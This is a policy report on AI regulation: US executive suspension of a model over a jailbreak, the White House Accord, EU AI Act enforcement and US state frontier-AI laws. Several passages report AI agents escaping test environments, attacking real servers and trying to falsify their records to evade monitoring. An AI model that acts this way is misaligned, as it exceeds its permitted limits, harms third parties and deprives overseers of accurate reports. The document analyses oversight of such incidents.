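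The settlement left open what would justify another suspension. Anthropic complained that governments had no agreed standard for when a jailbreak calls for action, and it began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Jailbreaks would be scored on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort they need and how easily others could find them. These criteria are sensible, and the Amazon technique would score low on the first if Anthropic's tests are right. But some of the companies drafting the scale would have their own models assessed under it, and the government could have published its own scale before sending the letter.

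After the Anthropic order, the White House also pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). The paper reports that informal negotiations ended both companies' restrictions within weeks.

The pressure on OpenAI weakens the suspicion that the government had singled out Anthropic. That suspicion was reasonable, since Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court over an earlier blacklisting and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Still, the government treated the two companies differently, and informal pressure is harder for outsiders to judge. A newspaper can publish a letter and a customer can challenge it in court, but a phone call from the White House may leave them nothing to publish or challenge.

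### The critique of presidential regulation

Ramzanali and Lenhart call the June measures "presidential regulation", a term from *Presidential Regulation* (Meyer and Sitaraman, 2025). Meyer and Sitaraman, both legal scholars, use the term when a president directly uses powers from the Constitution or from broad statutes to regulate the economy in ways that Congress did not explicitly contemplate. Their examples include Trump's controls on foreign equipment in the electricity grid and Biden's rules for AI developers, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the interests of national defence.

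Meyer and Sitaraman identify three features of this way of governing. The president exercises the power personally instead of leaving it to an agency. Courts review the president's decisions less closely than an agency's, especially on foreign affairs and national security. The president can also skip the procedures that slow agencies down, such as publishing a draft rule and answering public comments. They conclude that the process is "less transparent, less accountable, and less stable" than legislation or ordinary agency rules.

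They trace its growth to four causes: deadlock in Congress, broader theories of presidential power on both right and left, courts that now strike down ambitious agency rules more readily, and judges' deference to presidents on foreign affairs. Ironically for anyone who wants to restrain the executive, stricter court review of agencies has made direct action by the president more attractive.

The Fable 5 order does not fit the theory perfectly, because an agency issued it under an export statute and existing regulations. Its legal form is closer to what Elena Kagan, then a law professor and now a Supreme Court justice, called "presidential administration", in which the president directs how agencies use their powers. In practice, though, the order had most of the features that Meyer and Sitaraman object to. The letter was confidential until a news organisation published it, and Commerce did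 not invite comments or consult other agencies through a formal review.

Their complaint about accountability is partly about who gets heard. Passing a law requires compromise among representatives from the whole country, and agency procedures give affected people a chance to object. A president acting alone "decides which outside interest groups to consult" and which experts to ask, according to a passage quoted by the law review site Jotwell. In June the government heard from Amazon and Anthropic, while foreign customers lost the models without notice. In Axios's *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, said the government was willing to remove America's best models from foreign use "arbitrarily and abruptly". He said this showed that its decision makers no longer considered the strategy behind its AI export programme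 relevant.

Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile. Companies now have little basis for predicting what will trigger an order. Anthropic had cooperated before the release and still lost access to its market, which led HSF Kramer to ask how voluntary the government's voluntary review was.

### The case for acting in days

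The main argument for executive action is speed. Detection, the decision and enforcement all took place within the three days between Fable 5's release and its withdrawal. Congress is slower. The House passed its bill on remote access in January, and five months later it still was not law. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks believed, waiting for a statute would have left it open to attackers for months.

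Kagan argued that presidential control makes government more energetic, and more accountable because the public can see who is responsible. Her argument concerns a president who directs agencies openly, so it only partly supports the June order. Voters knew which administration had suspended Fable 5, but for the first few days they could not read the letter or learn what evidence was behind it.

The order was also easy to reverse, as Collingridge recommended when a technology's harms are uncertain. A suspension that ends after 18 days does less lasting damage than a badly drafted statute that stays in force for a decade. The instability that Meyer and Sitaraman describe can be an advantage when nobody yet knows how dangerous a model is. But the order also had significant drawbacks. Anthropic said it was recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and several European politicians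 cited the episode as a reason to build AI systems that Washington could not switch off.

None of these advantages depended on secrecy or on the lack of a standard. Commerce could have announced in advance how severe a jailbreak must be to justify suspending a model, and given CAISI a few days to test any reported jailbreak against that threshold. In an apparent emergency, it could have suspended the model first and required CAISI to publish a finding within a week. Either procedure would have been far quicker than legislation, and Anthropic would have known what it had to disprove.

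The president's authority to set up such a procedure alone is doubtful. The Civitas Institute argues that he has no legal basis for vetting models before release, because Congress did not pass the Defense Production Act and related emergency laws for that purpose. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Bills in Congress and a Treasury-backed plan for a new regulator would create more permanent arrangements.

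### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after his preferred term for AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, according to NDTV Profit. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

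Internal controls and board committees are first-party checks, and OpenAI already had a board committee for safety and security when it signed. An independent external auditor could add more, but the accord is unenforceable, so the company ultimately controls the auditor's selection, pay, access and right to publish. Whatever appointment procedure the signatories follow, a company can legally reject a candidate it dislikes.

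A company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty under it. The government could still retaliate in other ways, and after June the companies know it can act within hours. That threat may do more than the accord itself to keep them to their promises. But the president decides whether to retaliate, and a company on good terms with the White House might reasonably expect him not to.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, offers a more regular route. Since the mid-1990s it has used its authority over unfair or deceptive practices to police technology companies. It might treat a company's broken public promise about audits as deceptive, if the promise was precise enough for someone to prove the breach.

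### The Super Intelligence Force and the FTC inquiry

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

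The force's first task is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the role the federal government should play. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* gives the deadline as 120 days, or around 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. The force will also review how government agencies learn of breaches, hacks and other AI incidents, which is useful after OpenAI took at least ten days to tell Australia about the intrusion into its Medicare portal. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the force will recommend ways to improve the government's response, including under powers it already has. Those powers include the export controls that Commerce used in June, so the report gives the force a chance to propose a public threshold for using them.

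Its mandate may make that difficult. Trump asked the force both to keep the United States in the lead and to protect the public, and Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". Suspending an American model might protect the public but weaken that lead. The force's announced tasks so far are coordination, review and advice. CAISI does the testing, and the head of its parent department is not among the force's named leaders.

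The FTC's inquiry is closer to an investigation of the companies themselves. On 30 September an official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. The commission has the legal power to demand documents, so it could pursue questions that METR had agreed not to examine, such as why OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the June warning.

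It is uncertain how independent that investigation can be. On 29 June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. The ruling ended what Mukunda (2026) describes in *AI has no future without credible regulation* as almost a century of protection from political interference. Ferguson now oversees an inquiry into the leading AI companies while helping to run a force that is supposed to keep them ahead of foreign competitors. If the inquiry threatens to slow one of these companies down, the company's executives have good reason to appeal to the White House, which can remove Ferguson.

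## The European Union's AI Act: from law to enforcement

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. More than five years later, on 2 August 2026, it gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models and to fine companies that break them. The central duty for the most capable of these models is in Article 55, which requires their providers, the companies that place them on the EU market, to assess and reduce "systemic risks".

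The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely enough to damage public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives the examples of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Article 55 requires providers to test their models, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and protect the models against theft and attack.

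### Who fills in the details

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, wrote the duty in only a few lines. They did not specify, for example, how much help with a biological weapon is too much. That depends on decisions made at several levels.

| Layer | Who decides | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Parliament and Council | The duty, the computing threshold and the maximum fine |
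| Delegated act | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Changes to the threshold |
| Code of Practice | Independent experts, after a consultation | The steps of a risk assessment, outside testing, deadlines for reporting incidents |
| Harmonised standard | The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request | A technical method that counts as compliance |
| Safety framework | The provider | How much risk the provider will accept from its own models |

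The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have no supporting standards. The Commission's main AI assignment to CEN and CENELEC, given in May 2023 before legislators had agreed on those rules, covered high-risk systems such as recruitment software. Providers of general-purpose models have had to rely on the Code.

The Code in turn lets companies make the initial decision about how much risk is acceptable. A provider that signs it must define levels of risk for its models, explain which levels it considers acceptable, and either add safeguards or stop when a model exceeds those levels. The AI Office can challenge the provider's choices, which nobody could do when Anthropic rewrote its own policy in February.

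### The threshold of 10^25 operations

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication, and 10^25 is ten trillion trillion. For most language models, developers can estimate the total with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

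A token is a word or part of a word. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

Counting computation is useful because a provider can do it before training starts, when there is no model to test. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It can then argue that the model does not pose systemic risks despite its size, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument.

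Computation is only a rough guide to danger, however. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a dangerous model may fall below a threshold it would once have exceeded. The Commission can respond by changing the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. It can also designate a particular model below the threshold because its capabilities or impact match those of models above it.

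A scientific panel can prompt the Commission to act by sending a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk group. If the panel lacks evidence, it can ask the Commission to request information from the provider. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the experts took up their posts in June 2026. By then the duties for general-purpose AI models had applied for ten months, and enforcement was less than two months away.

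### What a provider gains by signing the Code

The Code of Practice appeared on 10 July 2025, 23 days before the duties it explains took effect. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral among the code's signatories. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk.

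Signing the Code gives a provider a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. The AI Office can check the provider against the Code's measures instead of examining the company's own method, and the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Signing does not give immunity, or even the formal presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard. A company that does not sign, such as Meta, which declined in July 2025, must show by other adequate means that it meets the same duties.

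Although the Code is voluntary, much of what the Commission now expects comes from it. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told journalists in November that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 requires testing but does not specify who must do it. The Code asks for independent outside evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when the provider cannot find a qualified evaluator.

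The Code also sets deadlines for the Act's requirement to report incidents "without undue delay". A signatory that learns its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach has five days to make a first report. The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal, though outside Europe, shows why a fixed deadline is more useful than "undue delay".

### What the Omnibus postponed

The best-known delay to the AI Act concerns its rules for "high-risk" systems, which are separate from its rules for general-purpose models. The Act identifies high-risk systems mainly by their use. For example, an employer's software for ranking job applicants is high-risk even if the model inside it is small.

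The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk duties were due to apply. It moved them as follows:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under existing safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

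Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the legislators' two reasons: the late arrival of harmonised standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate, robust and secure against attack, but a company needs a standard to know what level of accuracy will satisfy a regulator and how to measure it. The Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by the end of April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

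The missing national authorities caused a separate problem. National governments, rather than the AI Office, supervise most high-risk systems, and each country had until August 2025 to designate the authorities responsible. These authorities also approve the private organisations, called notified bodies, that carry out some conformity assessments, which are checks before sale that a system meets the Act's requirements.

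For most of the listed uses, including recruitment, the provider does this check itself. Some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, must be checked by a notified body if the provider has not applied harmonised standards. Delays to those standards mean that more companies need a notified body, and fewer are available because the national authorities that approve them were also set up late. A company could have had a finished biometric system in August 2026 that it could not lawfully sell.

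Some supporting documents were still unfinished months after the Omnibus passed. Uuk (2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*) reports that in November the Commission was still collecting comments on a draft form for assessing how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights. The duty to complete that form begins in December 2027.

The Commission first proposed starting the high-risk duties once the supporting standards were ready, with final deadlines in case they never were. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Fixed dates give companies certainty and remove an incentive for the many companies that help develop the standards to delay them. But the duties may again take effect before the standards are ready.

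The delay will also have effects after 2027. According to Legal 500, the rules will cover a system put on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Recruitment software that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years if its maker makes no significant changes to its design.

None of this postponed Article 55. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models centrally, so it did not have to wait for the 27 national governments, and the Code had taken the place of a standard.

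### From documents to a fine

The Act does not require the Commission to approve a general-purpose model before release. The first check is the provider's own risk assessment. If the provider has signed the Code, it describes this assessment in a report that the AI Office should normally receive by the time the model goes on sale.

The AI Office can then request documents and other information under Article 91. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

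Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself if the provider's answers are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts to do this and demand access to the model, including its source code. If an evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it.

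The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A provider can also be fined for refusing access to a model or giving misleading answers, even if the model is safe. Without this rule, a company could withhold evidence to prevent anyone from proving that it had broken its other duties.

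The Commission is a much more independent verifier than METR was at OpenAI, because it chooses its own experts, pays them with public money and can compel access. It is less open about what it learns, since it initially declined to name the companies it had questioned. It is also a political body that negotiates trade with the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* notes that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. The Commission still imposed €890 million in penalties on Google in July under another law, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

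### Thirty-six people

Legal powers are of little use without people who can test a frontier model. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began. Virkkunen has said that about ten companies have the most advanced models, which leaves between three and four staff for each. By comparison, the three investigators from METR and Redwood could not read all the material on a single incident at OpenAI.

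The unit can get help from the panel's 60 experts and from contractors. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Whistleblowers may help a small team most, because an employee can tell it which documents to request.

The Commission already had the power to evaluate models in September, but etailment reports that it was still building its own secure environments for testing them.

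Before August, the AI Office depended on companies' goodwill for access to their models. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI volunteered access to a model in the months before enforcement. Anthropic declined a meeting about its Mythos model with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office would ensure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began.

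### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, 22 days after gaining its powers, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but the earlier date is more likely because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on 26 August.

Accounts also differ on how many companies received them. Virkkunen told the Polish broadcaster TVN24 that about ten companies had received questions on safety and about 20 on copyright and training data (*Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. Her figures roughly match the spokesperson's total of more than 30.

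The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) explains that one question was whether companies ran their models in environments that the models could not break out of. The AI Office sent guidance on outside evaluation along with its questions. It was therefore starting to set rules as well as check compliance, because a provider that ignores the guidance can expect to be asked why.

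It is unclear how binding these first requests were. Mondaq describes requests for information as legally binding, but Mätzler reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information", and TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* quotes the spokesperson using a similar phrase. For some AI systems, the Act distinguishes simple requests, which a company may decline to answer, from formal decisions. Mondaq does not apply that distinction to general-purpose models, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request under Article 91, so a company that ignored one would be taking a considerable risk.

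The Commission sent a second set of questions, only to OpenAI and Anthropic, about the summer's escapes from test environments. It had been talking to both companies since July, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient, according to Constantin, who cites Euronews. Virkkunen told ECO and other journalists that the new questions were sent on Friday 6 November. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the contact was in October, perhaps because they meant an earlier request.

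The scientific panel contributed some of the questions. The Commission asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed. Uuk writes that it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires, but Virkkunen said the reports did not give her an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

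Replies to the Commission's requests for information arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. By then, 136 days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, the Commission had neither opened a formal case nor ordered a company to change anything.

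### Whether the Act covers an escape during testing

The Act itself may limit what the Commission can do, because it does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both companies' incidents happened during tests, and one of OpenAI's two models was an unreleased research model. MLex (2026) reports that some lawmakers and legal experts want to know whether the Act needs updating to cover such cases.

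The exemption might not apply, because it excludes testing in real-world conditions and the agents attacked real servers. But the Act defines real-world testing as something a developer does to gather data outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had intended its tests to stay isolated. The accident may therefore not count as real-world testing, even if it had real victims.

The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which requires providers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Virkkunen similarly says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48. A company could answer that the duty starts only when it places a model on the market, and that the Act cannot exempt research in one article and regulate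 it in another. The research exemption would be harder to invoke if the model was already on sale when the test took place.

In Anthropic's case, KultureGeek reports that the model reached the internet because of a configuration error at Irregular, an outside company running the tests. If Article 55 applies, using a contractor should not relieve Anthropic of its duty to assess the risk, but the Commission would have to establish what Anthropic knew about Irregular's setup.

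Timing could also matter, because the Hugging Face breach took place three weeks before the Commission could fine anyone, although the duty had applied since August 2025. The Commission would have a stronger case if it relied on risk assessments or safeguards that were still inadequate after 2 August. A company could challenge any fine before the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

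### Two explanations for the delay

Some critics conclude from the Act's history that detailed law cannot keep up with AI. The 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators agreed on such rules only in December 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT. The best evidence for this view is the research exemption, which made sense when an untested model could do little harm inside a laboratory but looks much harder to justify now that agents have broken out of one.

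But Article 55 states only a general duty and leaves the methods to documents that the Commission, outside experts and providers can revise without a new statute. Most of the wait after 2023 was also deliberate. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and legislators gave providers a year to prepare and the Commission a second year before it could impose fines, periods that faster drafting would not have shortened.

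The other explanation is that the law was workable but its institutions lacked people and time. This fits the high-risk delay much better, because the legislators who postponed those duties blamed delays in preparing standards and setting up authorities, and they left most of the duties in place. It also fits the late appointment of the scientific panel and the unfinished test environments. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several civil society groups and researchers call for more institutional capacity. They argue that the most demanding duties still depend on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about computing use and test results.

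More money would not have solved everything. CEN and CENELEC had to agree on measurable requirements for a technology when experts still disagree about how to test it, and extra staff can speed up that work only so far. The legislators also made the high-risk system depend on standards, national authorities and notified bodies all being ready by the same date. A larger budget would have made this design flaw less likely to cause problems, but would not have removed it.

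The Omnibus went from proposal to law in just over eight months. The EU can evidently amend the Act quickly when its governments agree, but agreeing to postpone a duty is easier than agreeing to extend one to work inside a company's laboratory.

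## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California regulates some work inside AI laboratories that the EU may exempt as research. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Among other duties, the largest developers must give state officials summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use in-house. New York and Illinois have since copied most of the law.

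Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 before signing SB 53 in September 2025. New York also softened its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The original bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but negotiated an amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026. The amendment replaced the act's main provisions with text close to California's and set the maximum penalties at $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for later ones.

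### Who the laws cover

All three states define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. By the formula given earlier for the EU's rule, training a model with one trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so the state laws cover such a model.

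A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have to write a safety framework, and the main civil penalties apply only to them. Smaller developers must still publish basic facts about a new model and report serious incidents.

A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but few sales could therefore train one of the world's most capable models without publishing a safety framework. New York's original act might have covered such a company because it identified large developers by their use of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that the amendment replaced this test with one based on revenue.

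California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Only the legislature can adopt the updates, whereas the EU can change its threshold without a new statute.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The three laws share a definition of catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of these things:

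- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information already available elsewhere in much the same form, so help with a textbook technique does not count. Each developer still has to define "expert-level" help in its own framework.

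The single-incident requirement also excludes some serious harms. If a model helped 30 unconnected poisoners kill two people each, 60 people would die, but each incident would fall far below the threshold.

### What developers must publish

A large developer must write a framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), lists ten topics the framework must address. They include how the company sets and tests capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally.

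New York's wording is slightly more demanding. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York's amendment, State Senate bill *S. 8828*, requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A company could satisfy California with a statement of principles that might not be enough in New York.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, or substantially changes an existing one, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security if published, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It sends the summaries on internal use of its models to the state, normally every three months, and these remain confidential.

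Nobody in government has to approve these documents. The main safeguard against dishonesty in them is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. California and Illinois also protect employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers there must give those employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send them monthly updates on any investigation. New York's act does not include these employee provisions.

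### Fifteen days or 72 hours

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state. The term covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

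| State | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovering the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that it happened | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general |

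If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

When the deadline starts matters as much as its length. Under California's rule, OpenAI could argue that it discovered the Hugging Face breach only on 20 July, despite weeks of warnings. In New York and Illinois, the deadline starts once a developer has learned enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company that fails to put its own evidence together has a weaker excuse.

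It is unclear whether the Hugging Face breach would count as a critical safety incident. It caused no known deaths or injuries, and nothing disclosed suggests $1 billion in damage, so only the provision on deception could apply. The agents' attempts to falsify their records seem to fit that provision, because the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could argue that these small trials did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI would make that judgement first, because it decides whether to file a report.

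The laws would have helped the operators of Australia's Medicare portal even less. None of the incident-reporting sections requires a developer to tell the victim, unless the emergency is life-threatening and the victim is an appropriate authority. A prompt report to California could have led officials there to warn Australia, but the law does not require them to.

### A weak framework, perfectly followed

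A large developer that breaks "its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty, which the attorney general must seek in court. California caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. None of the three laws sets a minimum safety standard that the framework must meet.

Suppose two large developers in California sell models that give some help with biological weapons. Each publishes a limit on how many more laboratory steps novices may complete with its model than without it.

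| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Published limit | 10% more steps | 100% more steps |
| Promised testing | Every three months | Once a year |
| Latest result | 5% | 80% |
| Conduct | Tests three days late, then releases the model | Tests on time, then releases the model |
| Has it broken its framework? | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty for doing so | $1 million | None |

Firm B's model gives an attacker far more help, but only Firm A has broken the law. Firm A's mistake is realistic, since Anthropic has admitted that it once finished a round of tests three days late. An attorney general might well ignore such a small breach, and the court must consider severity. Still, a lawyer advising either firm would recommend promising less and avoiding precise numbers.

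Firm B complies with the law if its framework covers all ten topics and describes its 100% limit accurately. The attorney general could object if the framework skipped a topic, which would break the law, or if Firm B claimed that the limit kept the public safe, which might be misleading.

A company can also lower its standards. It must publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days, but no official has to accept the justification. A change like Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause would be lawful under all three acts. It is unclear whether a company could relax a limit, release a model the next day and publish the new limit four weeks later. An attorney general could argue that the published framework binds the company until it publishes another.

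California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. They wanted to give the government and the public better information, and acknowledged that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care.

States have good reasons to start with disclosure. A legislature that fixed a 30% limit in 2025 could easily have chosen the wrong number or the wrong test, and would have needed another statute to correct it. Published frameworks let researchers compare companies and give lawmakers evidence for stricter rules. They also turn a voluntary promise into one that a state can enforce, which is an improvement on the position before 2026. A person harmed by Firm B's model might use the firm's framework as evidence of carelessness, because the new duties do not replace those under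 other laws.

All of this depends on someone outside the company reacting to a weak framework. Customers may care more about price and performance, and a competitor may treat Firm B's limit as permission to loosen its own. Disclosure would work better alongside a minimum standard. New York has come closest to creating a body that could write one, because its new office can make rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting and publication requirements. The office could perhaps require companies to state their limits in a common format, but it probably couldn't ban Firm B's limit, because its powers concern transparency and reporting.

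### What Illinois's auditors must check

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require outside safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but that developers do not have to publish a framework or undergo an audit until a year later.

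The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by both chambers, requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must check whether the developer has substantially complied with the section on frameworks and publication, including whether its framework covers the ten topics, whether it followed the framework and whether its public statements were accurate. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority.

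The audit would cover matters that METR had agreed not to examine at OpenAI. If a company's framework committed staff to stopping a test after a serious alert, the auditor could ask why they had let one continue. But the audit could take place up to a year later, so it would be better at finding a faulty procedure than at stopping an attack.

The law's protections for the auditor's independence are uneven:

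- **Selection:** The developer chooses. The auditor must have demonstrated competence and access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety, but no state body has to approve the choice.
- **Pay:** The developer pays, and may not make the fee depend on the result. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor may still hope for next year's contract, an incentive whose effects researchers have measured in Gujarat's factories.
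- **Access:** The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.
- **Publication:** The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It makes the redactions itself.

The attorney general and the emergency management agency can request access to the report, but the law allows the developer to redact these copies too. Another section exempts unredacted copies in the state's possession from public-records requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some, but the act does not explain how.

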